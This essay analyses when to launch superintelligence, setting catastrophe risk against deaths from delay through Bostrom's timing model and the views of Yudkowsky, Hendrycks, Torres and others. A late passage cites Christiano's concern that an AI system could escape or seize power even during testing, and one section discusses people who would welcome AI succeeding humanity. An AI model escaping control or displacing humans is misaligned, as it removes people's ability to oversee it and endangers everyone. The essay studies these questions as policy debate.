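For the average person, the best wait in this example is 9 to 15 years. That would suit someone about 50 years old, but it is far too long for the 80-year-old and much too short for the 20-year-old. The patient in the first row would want to launch immediately even if the risk were 80%.

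Wealth also affects how much risk is worth taking. In the choice between launching now and never, the highest acceptable risk was 33% if AI added only 20 years to people's lives. For someone so poor that AI would also make their life three times as good, the limit would be 78%.

Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it shortens the best delay, because the worst off have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and those who are old or ill can't wait for better odds. If each death during the delay counted 1.5 times as much as an average death, for instance, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.1 points to break even, rather than 0.76.

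Bostrom argues that lower life expectancy in poor countries outweighs the youth of their populations, which might otherwise give them more reason to delay AI. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is much smaller for the remaining years of people now alive, but it still exists.

Older people don't seem to see their interests the way the model describes them. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of Americans under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older Americans, and majorities in every age group said it was too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the country's use of AI was moving too fast.

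Bostrom's explanation would be that people may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, and that an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake. The respondents may also have been thinking about jobs or fraud, since neither pollster mentioned cures. But accelerationists who speak on behalf of the elderly should at least know that most elderly people tell pollsters AI is going too fast.

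### Full cups and fair innings

To favour the worst off, we also have to decide whether an 80-year-old is worse off than a 20-year-old. The older person has less time left, but has already lived four times as long. Bostrom doesn't think past years should count against anyone. He imagines a child of 10 and an adult of 20 with the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. One dose of a treatment is available, and it would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the child has a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years, when both will die at 30 without the treatment.

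He finds it more plausible to compare whole lives, from birth to death. He suggests that in rich countries, people of about 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived nearly everyone. On this measure, too, favouring the worst off would shorten the delay.

The opposite conclusion follows from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little, as if a life were a cup that can hold only so much. Old people would then have little to gain from a cure for ageing or to lose from a catastrophe, while young people could lose decades that matter. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before turning 70. If years after 70 count for nothing and life gets no better, AI can add only four years,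 and the highest risk worth taking is 10%.

Someone who supports a long delay for this reason comes close to deserving the name "deathist", because they think that death at 75 is no great loss, with or without AI.

The "fair innings" view sounds similar but is about fairness. Bioethicists such as John Harris have discussed the idea that everyone should get a normal lifespan, and that someone who dies young has been cheated of part of it. On this view, when there isn't enough treatment for everybody, people who haven't had their innings should come first. Someone can hold this view and still think that death at 90 is terrible. Bostrom adds that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years.

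It isn't obvious what fair innings implies for AI. The principle gives extra weight to healthy young people, who would benefit from a longer delay. But it also gives extra weight to a 30-year-old with cancer and to children in poor countries who will die before they are five, and they need cures as soon as possible.

Bostrom's reply to the full cup argument is that people confuse being old with the things that usually come with it. Old age now often brings pain, loneliness and the loss of abilities, so many people understandably don't want much more of it. If medicine could restore an 80-year-old's health and her friends were going to live long too, her life need not stop being worth living at any particular age.

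He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Researchers asked them how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People who might have to make decisions for them expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time.

This is good evidence against the idea that very old people don't much mind dying. It is weaker evidence for an early launch, because the researchers asked about a year of life, not centuries, and didn't offer the patients a gamble. It also counts against part of Bostrom's own argument, that people in poor health have less to lose, because someone who won't give up more than one month in twelve for excellent health evidently thinks life in a hospital bed is worth nearly as much as healthy life. If such patients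 should want an early launch, it is because they have little time left, not because they place a low value on that time.

### Treating humanity as one patient

The most common mistake with the surgery comparison is treating humanity as a single patient who will die without the operation and so should have it. A single patient bears the danger and also gets the benefit, whereas with AI a decision about timing moves the danger from some people to others.

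Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% if companies launch now and falls by a tenth each year they wait. After ten years, it will be about 7%. Averaged over everybody alive, waiting raises a person's chance of living through a successful launch from 80% to about 86%, even after counting everyone who dies during the wait. For the single patient, that would be enough to justify waiting. But while the chance rises to 92% for a healthy 20-year-old, it falls to about 19% for an 85-year-old, who has perhaps one chance in five of living another ten years.

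AI-risk advocates make the same mistake of ignoring differences in life expectancy when they say that humanity can wait. They are right about humanity as a whole, but most 85-year-olds don't have time to wait. Accelerationists make it when they say that "we" are all dying anyway, because a student with 60 years ahead of her is not in the same position as a patient with six months to live.

The delay in the example may still be fair. Governments often adopt policies that help more people than they hurt, and the 85-year-old might want the young to have better odds. But anyone who defends such a delay should give the figure for the 85-year-old along with the average, and say why they think it is acceptable.

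## What safety advocates say about death, and the same charge turned round

A person who supports a delay that takes away most of an 85-year-old's chance of a cure may be deeply sorry about it or may not care at all. We can't tell which from the policy, so we have to look at what they say about death when AI policy isn't the subject, and preferably at what they said before they had a policy to defend.

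### Yudkowsky on his brother's death

Few people want a longer delay than Yudkowsky or have written more bitterly about death. His brother Yehuda died on 1 November 2004, aged 19. The family didn't find out for three days because the body had no identification. Yudkowsky (2004) emailed the news to three mailing lists of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. The email is partly a eulogy and partly an attack on making peace with death.

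On the page where he later published the email, he calls death "a great evil". He used to say that he had four living grandparents and intended to still have four when the last star in the Milky Way burned out. When his grandmother spoke of the day his sister would tell her children about Yehuda, he was shocked that she could accept the loss, and wondered why she wasn't fighting with everything she had. He also counted deaths much as accelerationists do today, putting the toll at 150,000 a day and estimating that 20,000 people had died while he wrote.

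He urged readers to stop putting off talking to their relatives about cryonics. In his brother's memory, he gave $1,800 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked on AI. He suggested that anyone who objected to the institute donate instead to a foundation that hopes to defeat ageing through biomedical engineering.

One friend responded to the news with "We shall have to work faster", and Yudkowsky wrote that he would welcome similar condolences but no others. An accelerationist could fairly quote this against Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide ban. Someone on the lists answered that they would have to work smarter instead, which is closer to what Yudkowsky now believes. By his own account, he gave up on speed when he realised that alignment takes work that people would skip in a race, but he doesn't seem to have changed his mind about death.

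In *The Meaning That Immortality Gives to Life*, Yudkowsky disputes the argument, familiar from Kass, that death gives life its meaning. He writes that if somebody hit us all on the head with a baseball bat once a week, philosophers would soon discover amazing benefits in it, but nobody volunteers for it now. A woman once told him that she says kind things immediately because she might not meet the person again. He suggests that if she were immortal, she would find another reason to be kind, since she would be sure to meet everyone again. These examples show that people can find something beautiful to say about almost any fate they can't avoid, so philosophers' praise of death is weak evidence in its favour, though this doesn't prove Kass wrong about mortality.

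Eliezer Yudkowsky's *How to Seem (and Be) Deep* describes a Silicon Valley discussion group on death at which people said that death was a blessing in disguise. Yudkowsky, the only transhumanist there, did not share that view. Fight Aging!, the blog that proposed keeping the word "deathist" for people who obstruct life-extension research, called his post great.

### What he and Soares say about the cures

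Yudkowsky and Soares agree that smarter-than-human AI could bring cures far sooner, but reject the objection that delaying it would therefore lead to more deaths, because superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They also deny that the choice is now or never, and compare building it now to jumping off a cliff to escape discomfort at high altitude instead of looking for a path down. The alternatives they propose are gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI that does only narrow medical work. For people who will die before those succeed, they recommend preserving the brain in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They think these alternatives would give the sick a better chance than building superintelligence now, even if nobody else's interests counted.

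Whether that's true depends almost entirely on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. Take a patient who will die before a long delay ends. If launching now has a 95% chance of killing everyone, it gives her at most a 5% chance of a cure, and an experimental treatment or untried method of revival only has to beat that. If the risk is 20%, launching gives her up to an 80% chance, which those alternatives are unlikely to match. So the answer is a good one almost exclusively for people who are already nearly certain that launching now would kill everyone.

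It is better evidence about their attitude, because they implore anyone who cares about people alive today to speed up the alternatives. That would be a strange request if they didn't mind sick people dying.

### Amodei, Harris and Pierson

Amodei opens his essay on pacing with the good that AI could do, and writes that he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. His father might well have lived if medicine had moved a few years faster, and Amodei now asks for a policy that could put other people's fathers in the same position.

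The facts about Amodei's father make it very likely that he has noticed the harm a delay can do. A sceptic might discount what he says about his feelings, because he runs a company that sells AI and was writing to persuade, but the facts are harder to discount.

Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, interviewed Javorsky in a Center for Humane Technology episode. He puts the accelerationists' case about as strongly as they do, saying that if AI really can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is "essentially letting people die". He doubts that superintelligence would cure it, but this answers only the causal claim. If Javorsky were wrong about the medicine, Harris would need a second answer, probably that slowing AI saves more people than it loses.

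Emma Pierson has more to lose from a delay than either man. She is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and at 20 she learned that she carries a mutation that makes breast, ovarian and other cancers much more likely. In her June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she recalls meeting Amodei outside a Stanford coffee shop. He was a researcher who shared her dream of using AI to detect cancer, and he became her mentor and warned her away from cancer-screening companies that exaggerated what they could do.

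Pierson is 35. A few weeks before the essay appeared, surgeons removed her ovaries, which brought on immediate menopause and left her unable to conceive naturally. Her mother had breast cancer at 45. By age 40, a carrier's risk of breast cancer reaches one in four, double the average woman's lifetime risk. Pierson writes that now would be a fabulous time for a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, but that she still hopes the next big model will disappoint.

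One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect the cancer cure. An AI can play any number of chess games against itself, but cancer data come from experiments and trials that nobody can run at the speed of a computer, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She also thinks scientists have yet to take full advantage of existing AI.

Her other reason is that powerful models affect far more than medicine, and institutions aren't ready for them. She gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. The company feared that someone would use the model to develop biological weapons, so at first it blocked it from answering most basic questions about biology, which made it much less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down completely, so its quick release did very little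 for patients.

Pierson's title suggests a larger sacrifice than she argues for, because she thinks she would lose little from a slower pace. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would wait longer for medical gains if society got more time to handle problems such as inequality, surveillance and warfare. Another woman with the same mutation, and more faith in AI, could reasonably refuse that trade, and Pierson can't accept it on her behalf. But someone who has her ovaries removed at 35 to improve her odds of survival clearly does not want to die.

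### Accepting deaths and not minding them

Some evidence does support the charge. Many pause advocates told Barnett that a pause could be worth it even if billions of people died early. In a message he later deleted, Yudkowsky was willing to lose everyone except enough survivors to keep the species going. He has also called for a worldwide limit on AI training that governments would enforce militarily if necessary, which could mean killing people as well as failing to cure them.

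These advocates would accept a great many deaths, but they may still mind them. The captain of a flooding ship might order the crew to seal a compartment with six sailors inside, because otherwise the ship would sink with everyone aboard. A captain who minded their deaths, unlike one who didn't, would ask whether the six could climb out through a hatch without endangering the ship, and would send someone to open it if they could.

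An advocate's indifference to death would therefore show most clearly when saving lives would not set back his cause. An indifferent advocate would oppose exempting medical AI from a pause even though he could not say what danger it posed. He would not care how many people might die during the delay or what would have to happen before it could end. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly don't fit this description, since they want medical research to go faster. We can't judge from Barnett's question whether the people he spoke to fit it, because he asked how much loss they would accept, not whether they would look for a way to reduce it.

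Some people in these circles doubt that death is so terrible. In *Not Very Anti-Death*, the effective altruist Jeff Kaufman considers a world in which people live much longer. He likes that they wouldn't have to watch friends and family die and would have time to build very old friendships. But he worries that there would be dramatically fewer children, and that progress might slow because people have trouble moving on from what they first learned. He concludes that defeating death matters only to the extent that a year in a longer life is better than a year in a shorter one. If all years were equally good, one person living 160 years would be no better than two living 80 each.

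Kaufman doesn't praise death, and the post is about lifespans in general. But someone who held this view and also wanted a very long pause would fit the accusation better than Yudkowsky does, because they would see no great loss in one generation dying at the usual age and another taking its place. Many ordinary supporters of a slowdown may think something similar. Several of the movement's founders were transhumanists, but most Americans who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast are not.

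### Suicidal compassion

AI-risk advocates also accuse some of their opponents of being willing to let people die. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people who want superintelligence quickly admit, more quietly, that they want personal immortality and would risk every adult and child on the planet for a small chance of it. They call this "mustache-twirling villainy". Like Barnett's evidence, their claim rests on what people said in conversation, and nobody else can check how many said it or how seriously they meant it.

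A LessWrong reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper compared its person-affecting stance to someone not wanting to die but being indifferent to killing other people. This is an unfair description of Bostrom's model, which counts every living person equally. The reader may have meant that leaving out future people is as arbitrary as leaving out one's neighbours. Bostrom had already said that he doesn't endorse the stance.

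Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made a more systematic charge in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He is an AI-risk advocate himself, and many of the people he accuses work on AI safety. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being and give no preference to humans.
2. AIs may turn out to be conscious, capable of far more happiness than humans, and far more numerous.
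3. Total utilitarianism would then recommend giving AIs nearly everything, even if humans died out.
4. Many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way.
5. If they had to choose between making sure that humans survive and a universe full of blissful AIs, they might gamble with human survival.

The first three steps are about a moral theory, and Hendrycks is largely right about it. The figures from *Astronomical Waste* imply that a strict utilitarian who expects AI successors to live as well as we do should launch superintelligence even if it is certain to kill everyone.

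Hendrycks also cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss AIs that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans can. As he describes it, they suggest a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, but if the resources were the 10¹³ stars of our supercluster, humans would get a billion stars, or about one for every eight people alive. A utilitarian could therefore keep humanity in great comfort while barely reducing total well-being. Hendrycks worries that nobody may be able to guarantee humans that small share, in which case utilitarianism does favour the AIs.

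Hendrycks's evidence about what people believe is weaker. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter for survival. Hendrycks uses the 10% to support his claim that utilitarian logic is more common among the leaders of AI than the survival argument. But Critch was estimating the views of the whole profession, and someone can believe that AIs will be morally better than us without being a utilitarian.

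When Hendrycks discusses particular people, he mostly lists their connections. Amodei, for instance, shared a house in 2016 with a founder of two central effective altruist organisations, but sharing a house with someone is weak evidence of sharing their philosophy. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, yet he suggests that the US government might eventually block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" at AI companies. That would penalise people for a choice they haven't made and may never face.

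His case is stronger when he cites what people have argued for. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks we should hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Adelstein is openly willing to give up human control, but that doesn't mean he is willing to see humans die, since he might expect such AIs to look after us very well.

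One paper can reveal little about its author. Shulman also wrote, with Thornley, the paper on preventing catastrophes, in which they say voters can rightly refuse to make extreme sacrifices for future generations. Someone who had read only one of his two papers would probably have guessed wrong about the other.

### How effective altruists answered

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, recommended Hendrycks's essay as one in which the movement was "fairly stereotyped", and told members to be ready with an answer. Readers suggested several answers. One pointed out that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has to solve alignment first, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals wouldn't make humans or AIs happy. A utilitarian of the kind Hendrycks fears would therefore have a strong reason to slow down, at least until researchers knew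 how to produce happy AIs.

One reply in the same discussion is that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. This is true of many of them, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. Hendrycks recalls that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished between risks to all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI, and risks to humans in particular. If happy AIs replaced us, only the second kind of disaster would have happened. So effective altruists who say they fear extinction need to say which kind they mean. Habryka, for one, has answered clearly that we have obligations to the people who come after us.

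One reader also said that AI lives might contain no well-being or a great deal of misery, which is a reason Barnett allows. That reason would no longer apply if somebody showed that AIs were happy, and Hendrycks worries about what would happen then.

Another objection was that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. His alternative, Eigenism, gives people more weight the more closely one is connected to them. According to one reader, it implies that the family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. If that is right, the theory has a serious problem, though utilitarians could still be as dangerous as he says.

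In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future.

### People who would welcome successors

Hendrycks also criticizes people who think AI should replace us because it will be more intelligent. He calls them accelerationists, though most people who want AI quickly want it for other reasons. His other term, "successionists", is clearer, and he uses it for anyone who thinks AIs should take our place.

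Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, was asked about AI causing human extinction. He said that if we were really holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that we shouldn't resist. It also gives a second-hand report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction and protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

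Sutton was talking about extinction itself, not about how fast companies should build AI, so his answer is the kind of evidence that could support the attitude claim. He may grieve for people he knows as much as anyone does, but he said he could accept the end of humanity under some circumstances. Nothing comparable in Yudkowsky's writing suggests that Yudkowsky is content for people to die of old age.

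Not everyone who wants fast AI shares Sutton's view. Andreessen complains that slow AI lets people die, which suggests he cares whether humans live. Barnett would accept a delay that cut the risk by enough, as he should if he cares about the people who might die in a catastrophe.

There may be more successionists than we hear from. Hendrycks mentions an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who said he had lost his job because of posts about his philosophy of AI, and suggests that others keep quiet for fear of losing theirs. That is plausible, but we can't identify successionists by their silence, because that would implicate every quiet engineer.

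### Torres's case against both camps

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long criticised longtermism, thinks safety researchers and successionists have more in common than they admit. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres calls the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist". On Torres's account, the field's founders wanted humanity to become a new "posthuman" species that would spread through space, largely as digital minds. They realised that the powerful technologies needed for this utopia could also kill everyone. A ban would have prevented the utopia as well as the danger, so they tried to make superintelligence safe instead. In this tradition, an "aligned" superintelligence is one that brings about the utopia.

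In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres separates people who want machines to displace us from people who want to become posthuman themselves, and counts both as favouring extinction. Torres puts Altman in the second group, since he has said that we will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines and has signed up to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Amodei is also in this group, having written that AI might greatly increase the human lifespan and that digital minds might someday help humanity to transcend its physical limits. Torres grants that a person could want posthumans and still want ordinary humans to live alongside them, but finds this totally implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources.

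"Extinction" covers two very different events here. A superintelligence could kill all eight billion people. Or everybody alive could choose to become a digital mind, and if the process really preserved them, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct but nobody would have died. Perhaps no such process would preserve a person, and choosing it would then be a terrible mistake, but the people who sign up for it are trying to stay alive.

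Torres also relies on a prediction that posthumans would let the rest of us die out. If that's right, it would be an excellent reason to oppose creating them. But people who expect humans and posthumans to coexist don't want humans to disappear just because Torres expects it. An accelerationist who concludes that supporters of a pause must be fine with the deaths it would cause is also inferring a wish from a predicted result.

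Torres has better evidence about Yudkowsky, who once asked whether humans might be "too sad in some ways" to keep around. The remark is about humanity itself, and it suggests he doesn't think people should stay as they are for ever. He and Soares say openly that they dream of transhumanist futures. But given how Yudkowsky wrote about his brother, the remark is much weaker evidence that he would be content for anybody to die.

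The accelerationists' charge against Yudkowsky is also hard to reconcile with Torres's. They suspect he is willing to let people die of old age, while Torres objects that he wants people to escape biology altogether. If Torres is right about what Yudkowsky wants, Yudkowsky can't be a deathist.

### Guessing the motive from the policy

People on all sides of this dispute tend to guess others' motives from the policies they support. Critics have explained calls to slow AI as indifference to death, as part of a plan to replace humanity, and as a trick to make money. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to the last of these explanations, in which some cynics say that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, or so that governments will allow only a few big firms to build AI. Alexander replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings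 before they had companies, and that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or some similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

This is a good way to test an alleged motive, and Yudkowsky's 2004 email is useful for the same reason. But the test can't settle everything, because someone who sincerely feared AI in 2010 may still be pleased today by a rule that holds back their competitors.

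The same caution applies to people who want speed. According to the record on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he thinks companies keep racing because some people believe somebody else will build the technology if they don't, some want to make a lot of money, and some want AI to replace humanity. Others, like Barnett, want the cures. An executive with any of these motives could fund the same research and oppose the same pause.

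Telling such people apart requires a situation in which their motives would lead them to act differently. Suppose governments could prove that every rival company had stopped. An executive who was racing only because of the rivals would be relieved. One who wanted cures would ask how long the halt would last and whether medical work could continue. One who wanted AI to inherit the world would still object to the halt, even after learning that the AI was almost certain to kill everyone.

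## Ways to be cautious at a lower cost in lives

Anyone who wants to delay superintelligence and cares about the people who would die during the delay has good reason to look for other ways to keep them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested some, including narrow medical AI and preserving the brains of the dying. Governments could also fund more research on ageing, or time a pause to do the most good. These options differ greatly in how many lives they could save and how well they have been tested.

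### Medical AI during a pause

A pause in building more capable general models needn't stop medical AI. Governments could exempt specialised systems, such as those that choose drug targets or read scans, and let doctors and scientists keep the general models they already use. The simplest rule would cap the computing power used to train any one model, since specialised medical systems usually need far less than the largest general models.

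How many lives this saves depends on how much of the expected medical progress these tools could deliver without better general models. For a five-year pause, the full count was 310 million lives lost, and the break-even was 3.8 percentage points. If the exempt tools could deliver half of the progress, at most 155 million lives would be lost, and the pause would break even at 1.9 points. If they could deliver only a tenth, the figures would be 279 million and 3.4 points.

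People who think specialised AI is enough can point to rentosertib and the Swedish breast screening trial, neither of which needed a frontier model. They can also cite Constantin (2026), *Can AI cure cancer?*, which reports that Amodei told investors AI could cure cancer within a decade, and that doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this timeline impossible. But these doubts support the case for a pause only if something other than a shortage of intelligence, such as slow trials, is holding up the cure.

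The objection that specialised AI can't replace superintelligence is most convincing for ageing. Barnett has pointed out that ageing is the result of many kinds of accumulated damage, not a single condition. A specialised system can pick out a promising protein in one lung disease, but somebody still has to work out which kinds of damage matter most and how they interact. An accelerationist would say we need superintelligence for this work. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI could in principle lead to a breakthrough against ageing, but thinks this more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

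Both answers could be right, for pauses of different lengths. If Pierson is right that scientists haven't yet taken full advantage of existing AI, medicine would probably lose little in the first year or two of a pause. As the pause went on, researchers would use up the easier applications, and patients would miss out on more of what a better model could have found. The exemption is therefore a much better defence of a two-year pause than of a thirty-year ban.

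A medical exemption would also be hard to police. A company could describe general research as medical, and a system that is very good at biology might help someone design a disease as well as a drug. Inspectors would therefore have to judge systems by what they can do rather than by what their makers call them. Bostrom worries that exempting national security from a pause would push AI work into the military, and a medical exemption could similarly attract projects that have little to do with medicine.

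### Progress against ageing

People could also make a delay less deadly by lowering the death rate without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without AGI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, when the risk from launching it would be minimal, because we would be less likely to die during that wait than during ten years now.

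We can check this by counting five years at today's death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it. The 45 years are equivalent to 4.5 years at today's rate, so the total is 9.5 years. In Bostrom's model, where 2.5% of people die each year, about 21% of people alive today would die during the 50 years, compared with about 71% without the breakthrough.

The same thing happens in his basic timing model. If the death rate fell by 90% today, the best wait in the earlier 50% example would rise from 9.4 years to about 32, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to under 2%. Progress against ageing therefore means that far fewer people die during each year of delay, and people who want a long delay should be among its strongest supporters.

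Bostrom notes that once people can see a large fall in death rates coming, they can already expect to live longer, and so can wait longer for AGI. Convincing trial results could therefore change the best launch date years before most patients got the treatment. But he thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise, because AI just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or start a major war. In that case, the best pause would be shorter.

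His example also treats slower ageing as equivalent to a lower death rate, which is roughly true for the young but not for the old. An 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying each year. If her ageing slowed to a tenth of its present speed, her yearly chance of dying would still be at least 5%, so she would have at best about a one in ten chance of living another 45 years. To make a 50-year wait acceptable to her, medicine would have to reverse the damage she already has.

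Barnett agrees that very little money goes to research labelled as anti-ageing, but adds that a large share of ordinary medical research is meant to help older people. He also counts campaigns against smoking as efforts to slow ageing, since they reduced the damage to smokers' lungs. He expects that if a treatment for ageing worked, people would pay a lot for it and subsidies would have wide political support.

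Proving that such a treatment works takes a long time. The organisers of TAME, a proposed American trial of the cheap diabetes drug metformin, want to follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to see whether it delays the diseases of old age. They have spent years trying to fund it. Governments could pay for trials like this whatever they decide about AI.

Faster trials would help too, but they only partly answer the accelerationist. Suppose trials took six years instead of eight, and a pause delayed the discovery of a drug by a year. Patients would get the drug a year sooner than under today's rules, but a year later than with faster trials and no pause. Faster trials reduce the deaths caused by the pause itself only when they bring forward treatments that don't depend on the delayed AI, because fewer people would then need superintelligence to save them. Trials can also be too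 quick, as the heart deaths among patients on Uloric showed.

### Preserving the dying

Cryonics is for people who will die before any of this works. After a patient's legal death, technicians cool the body, or only the head, replace the blood with chemicals that limit ice damage, and store the remains in liquid nitrogen at about −196°C.

Nobody has revived a person, or any other adult mammal, after storage like this. The best results are for single organs. In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported storing rat kidneys at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, then warming them and transplanting them into rats that lived on them. In 2018, a team won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that the connections between its cells were still visible under an electron microscope, but it used a chemical fixative whose effects nobody knows how to reverse. These results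 are good reasons to think that a brain's structure can survive storage, but weak evidence that anyone could revive the person.

In recent years, American providers have charged from about $28,000 to more than $200,000 for cryonics. If half of the 62 million people who die each year chose the cheapest service, it would cost about $870 billion a year. If cryonics worked for one in ten of them, it would eventually save about three million of each year's patients, as long as superintelligence or some other technology could revive them. A launch of superintelligence that killed everyone would presumably also end the frozen patients' chances of revival.

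In his forum exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt suggested that ultra-low-cost cryonics, which nobody yet offers, might make saving a life about twenty times cheaper. He thought that promoting it might then be a better use of effort than speeding up AI, even for someone who strongly favours acceleration. He didn't say which current cost he was comparing it with. The best charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, and a twentieth of that is $250. If cryonics has a 10% chance of working, each preservation would have to cost $25 to match that figure, which is less than a thousandth of today's lowest price. Rich countries often pay far more than $5,000 to save a life, so a twentieth of their cost would be easier to reach.

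Greenblatt also didn't think cryonics made much difference to how much risk people should accept to get AI sooner. That seems right, at least for the 85-year-old in the earlier example, whose chance of living through a successful launch fell from 80% to about 19% if companies waited ten years. A 10% chance that preservation works would raise that to about 26%. Preservation would have to work about 83% of the time to bring her chance back to 80%.

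The strongest argument for cryonics as a policy is that patients could choose it without putting anyone else at risk. At present, governments would probably get more from funding research into better and cheaper preservation than from paying for the existing kind. It would be wrong to tell dying people that a delay does them no harm because they can be frozen.

### A short pause, late

Bostrom would hold the delay until AGI exists. His plan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", relies on the large gains in safety he expects at that point.

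He assumes that safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year before AGI exists, and faster once it does. If the risk is 50%, a year of work before AGI would lower it to 47.5%, which saves about 205 million lives on average. The first year of work after the system exists would lower it from 50% to about 28%, which saves about 1.8 billion. Either year of delay would cause at most 62 million deaths. If his rates are right, a year's pause is far more valuable after the system exists than before, but the rates are guesses.

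Medicine might also benefit from the system before its release. Bostrom mentions specialised uses of AGI that wouldn't require full deployment. A company could keep the system closed, ask it for drug candidates and send the best ones to ordinary trials. Some cures would then be in development during the pause, provided the system was safe enough even for this use.

A late pause might also be easier to explain to the public. Patel (2026) introduces the debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." But the debate also shows how hard it would be to know when to pause. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that a burst of rapid progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while his opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, puts the chance at about 20%. People who wait for clear signs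 of danger may recognise them too late.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He worries that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still rapidly improving, and the companies would then have to keep going even if they saw their own models going wrong. On this view, companies may need to pause early to keep the option of pausing later.

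He also argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of controlling it. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's plan, because in his model AI can kill everyone only after somebody launches it. If the system can escape or seize power during testing, the period before launch is dangerous too. Bostrom notes that there may be no single moment of launch, only a gradual spread of more capable systems, which would make it harder to say when the pause should begin.

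Even if the timing were clear, companies might not stop. According to Shortform's *#2525*, Bostrom said on Joe Rogan's podcast that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but he doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible with so much competition. Governments would therefore probably have to agree well in advance on the pause and how to enforce it.

So far, companies have offered something smaller. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training each new frontier model before using it for their own AI research, and Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to these waits. The total delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly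 worse. The table also shows the maximum number of lives lost to each delay, with Bostrom's late pause for comparison.

| Proposal | Delay to superintelligence | Lives it could cost | Risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |
| One late pause of 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 81 million | 1 point |

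The actual number of deaths caused by the two waits should be lower still. Anthropic's promise covers only research aimed at making future AI more capable, so cancer researchers could use a new model on the first day if the company chose to release it.

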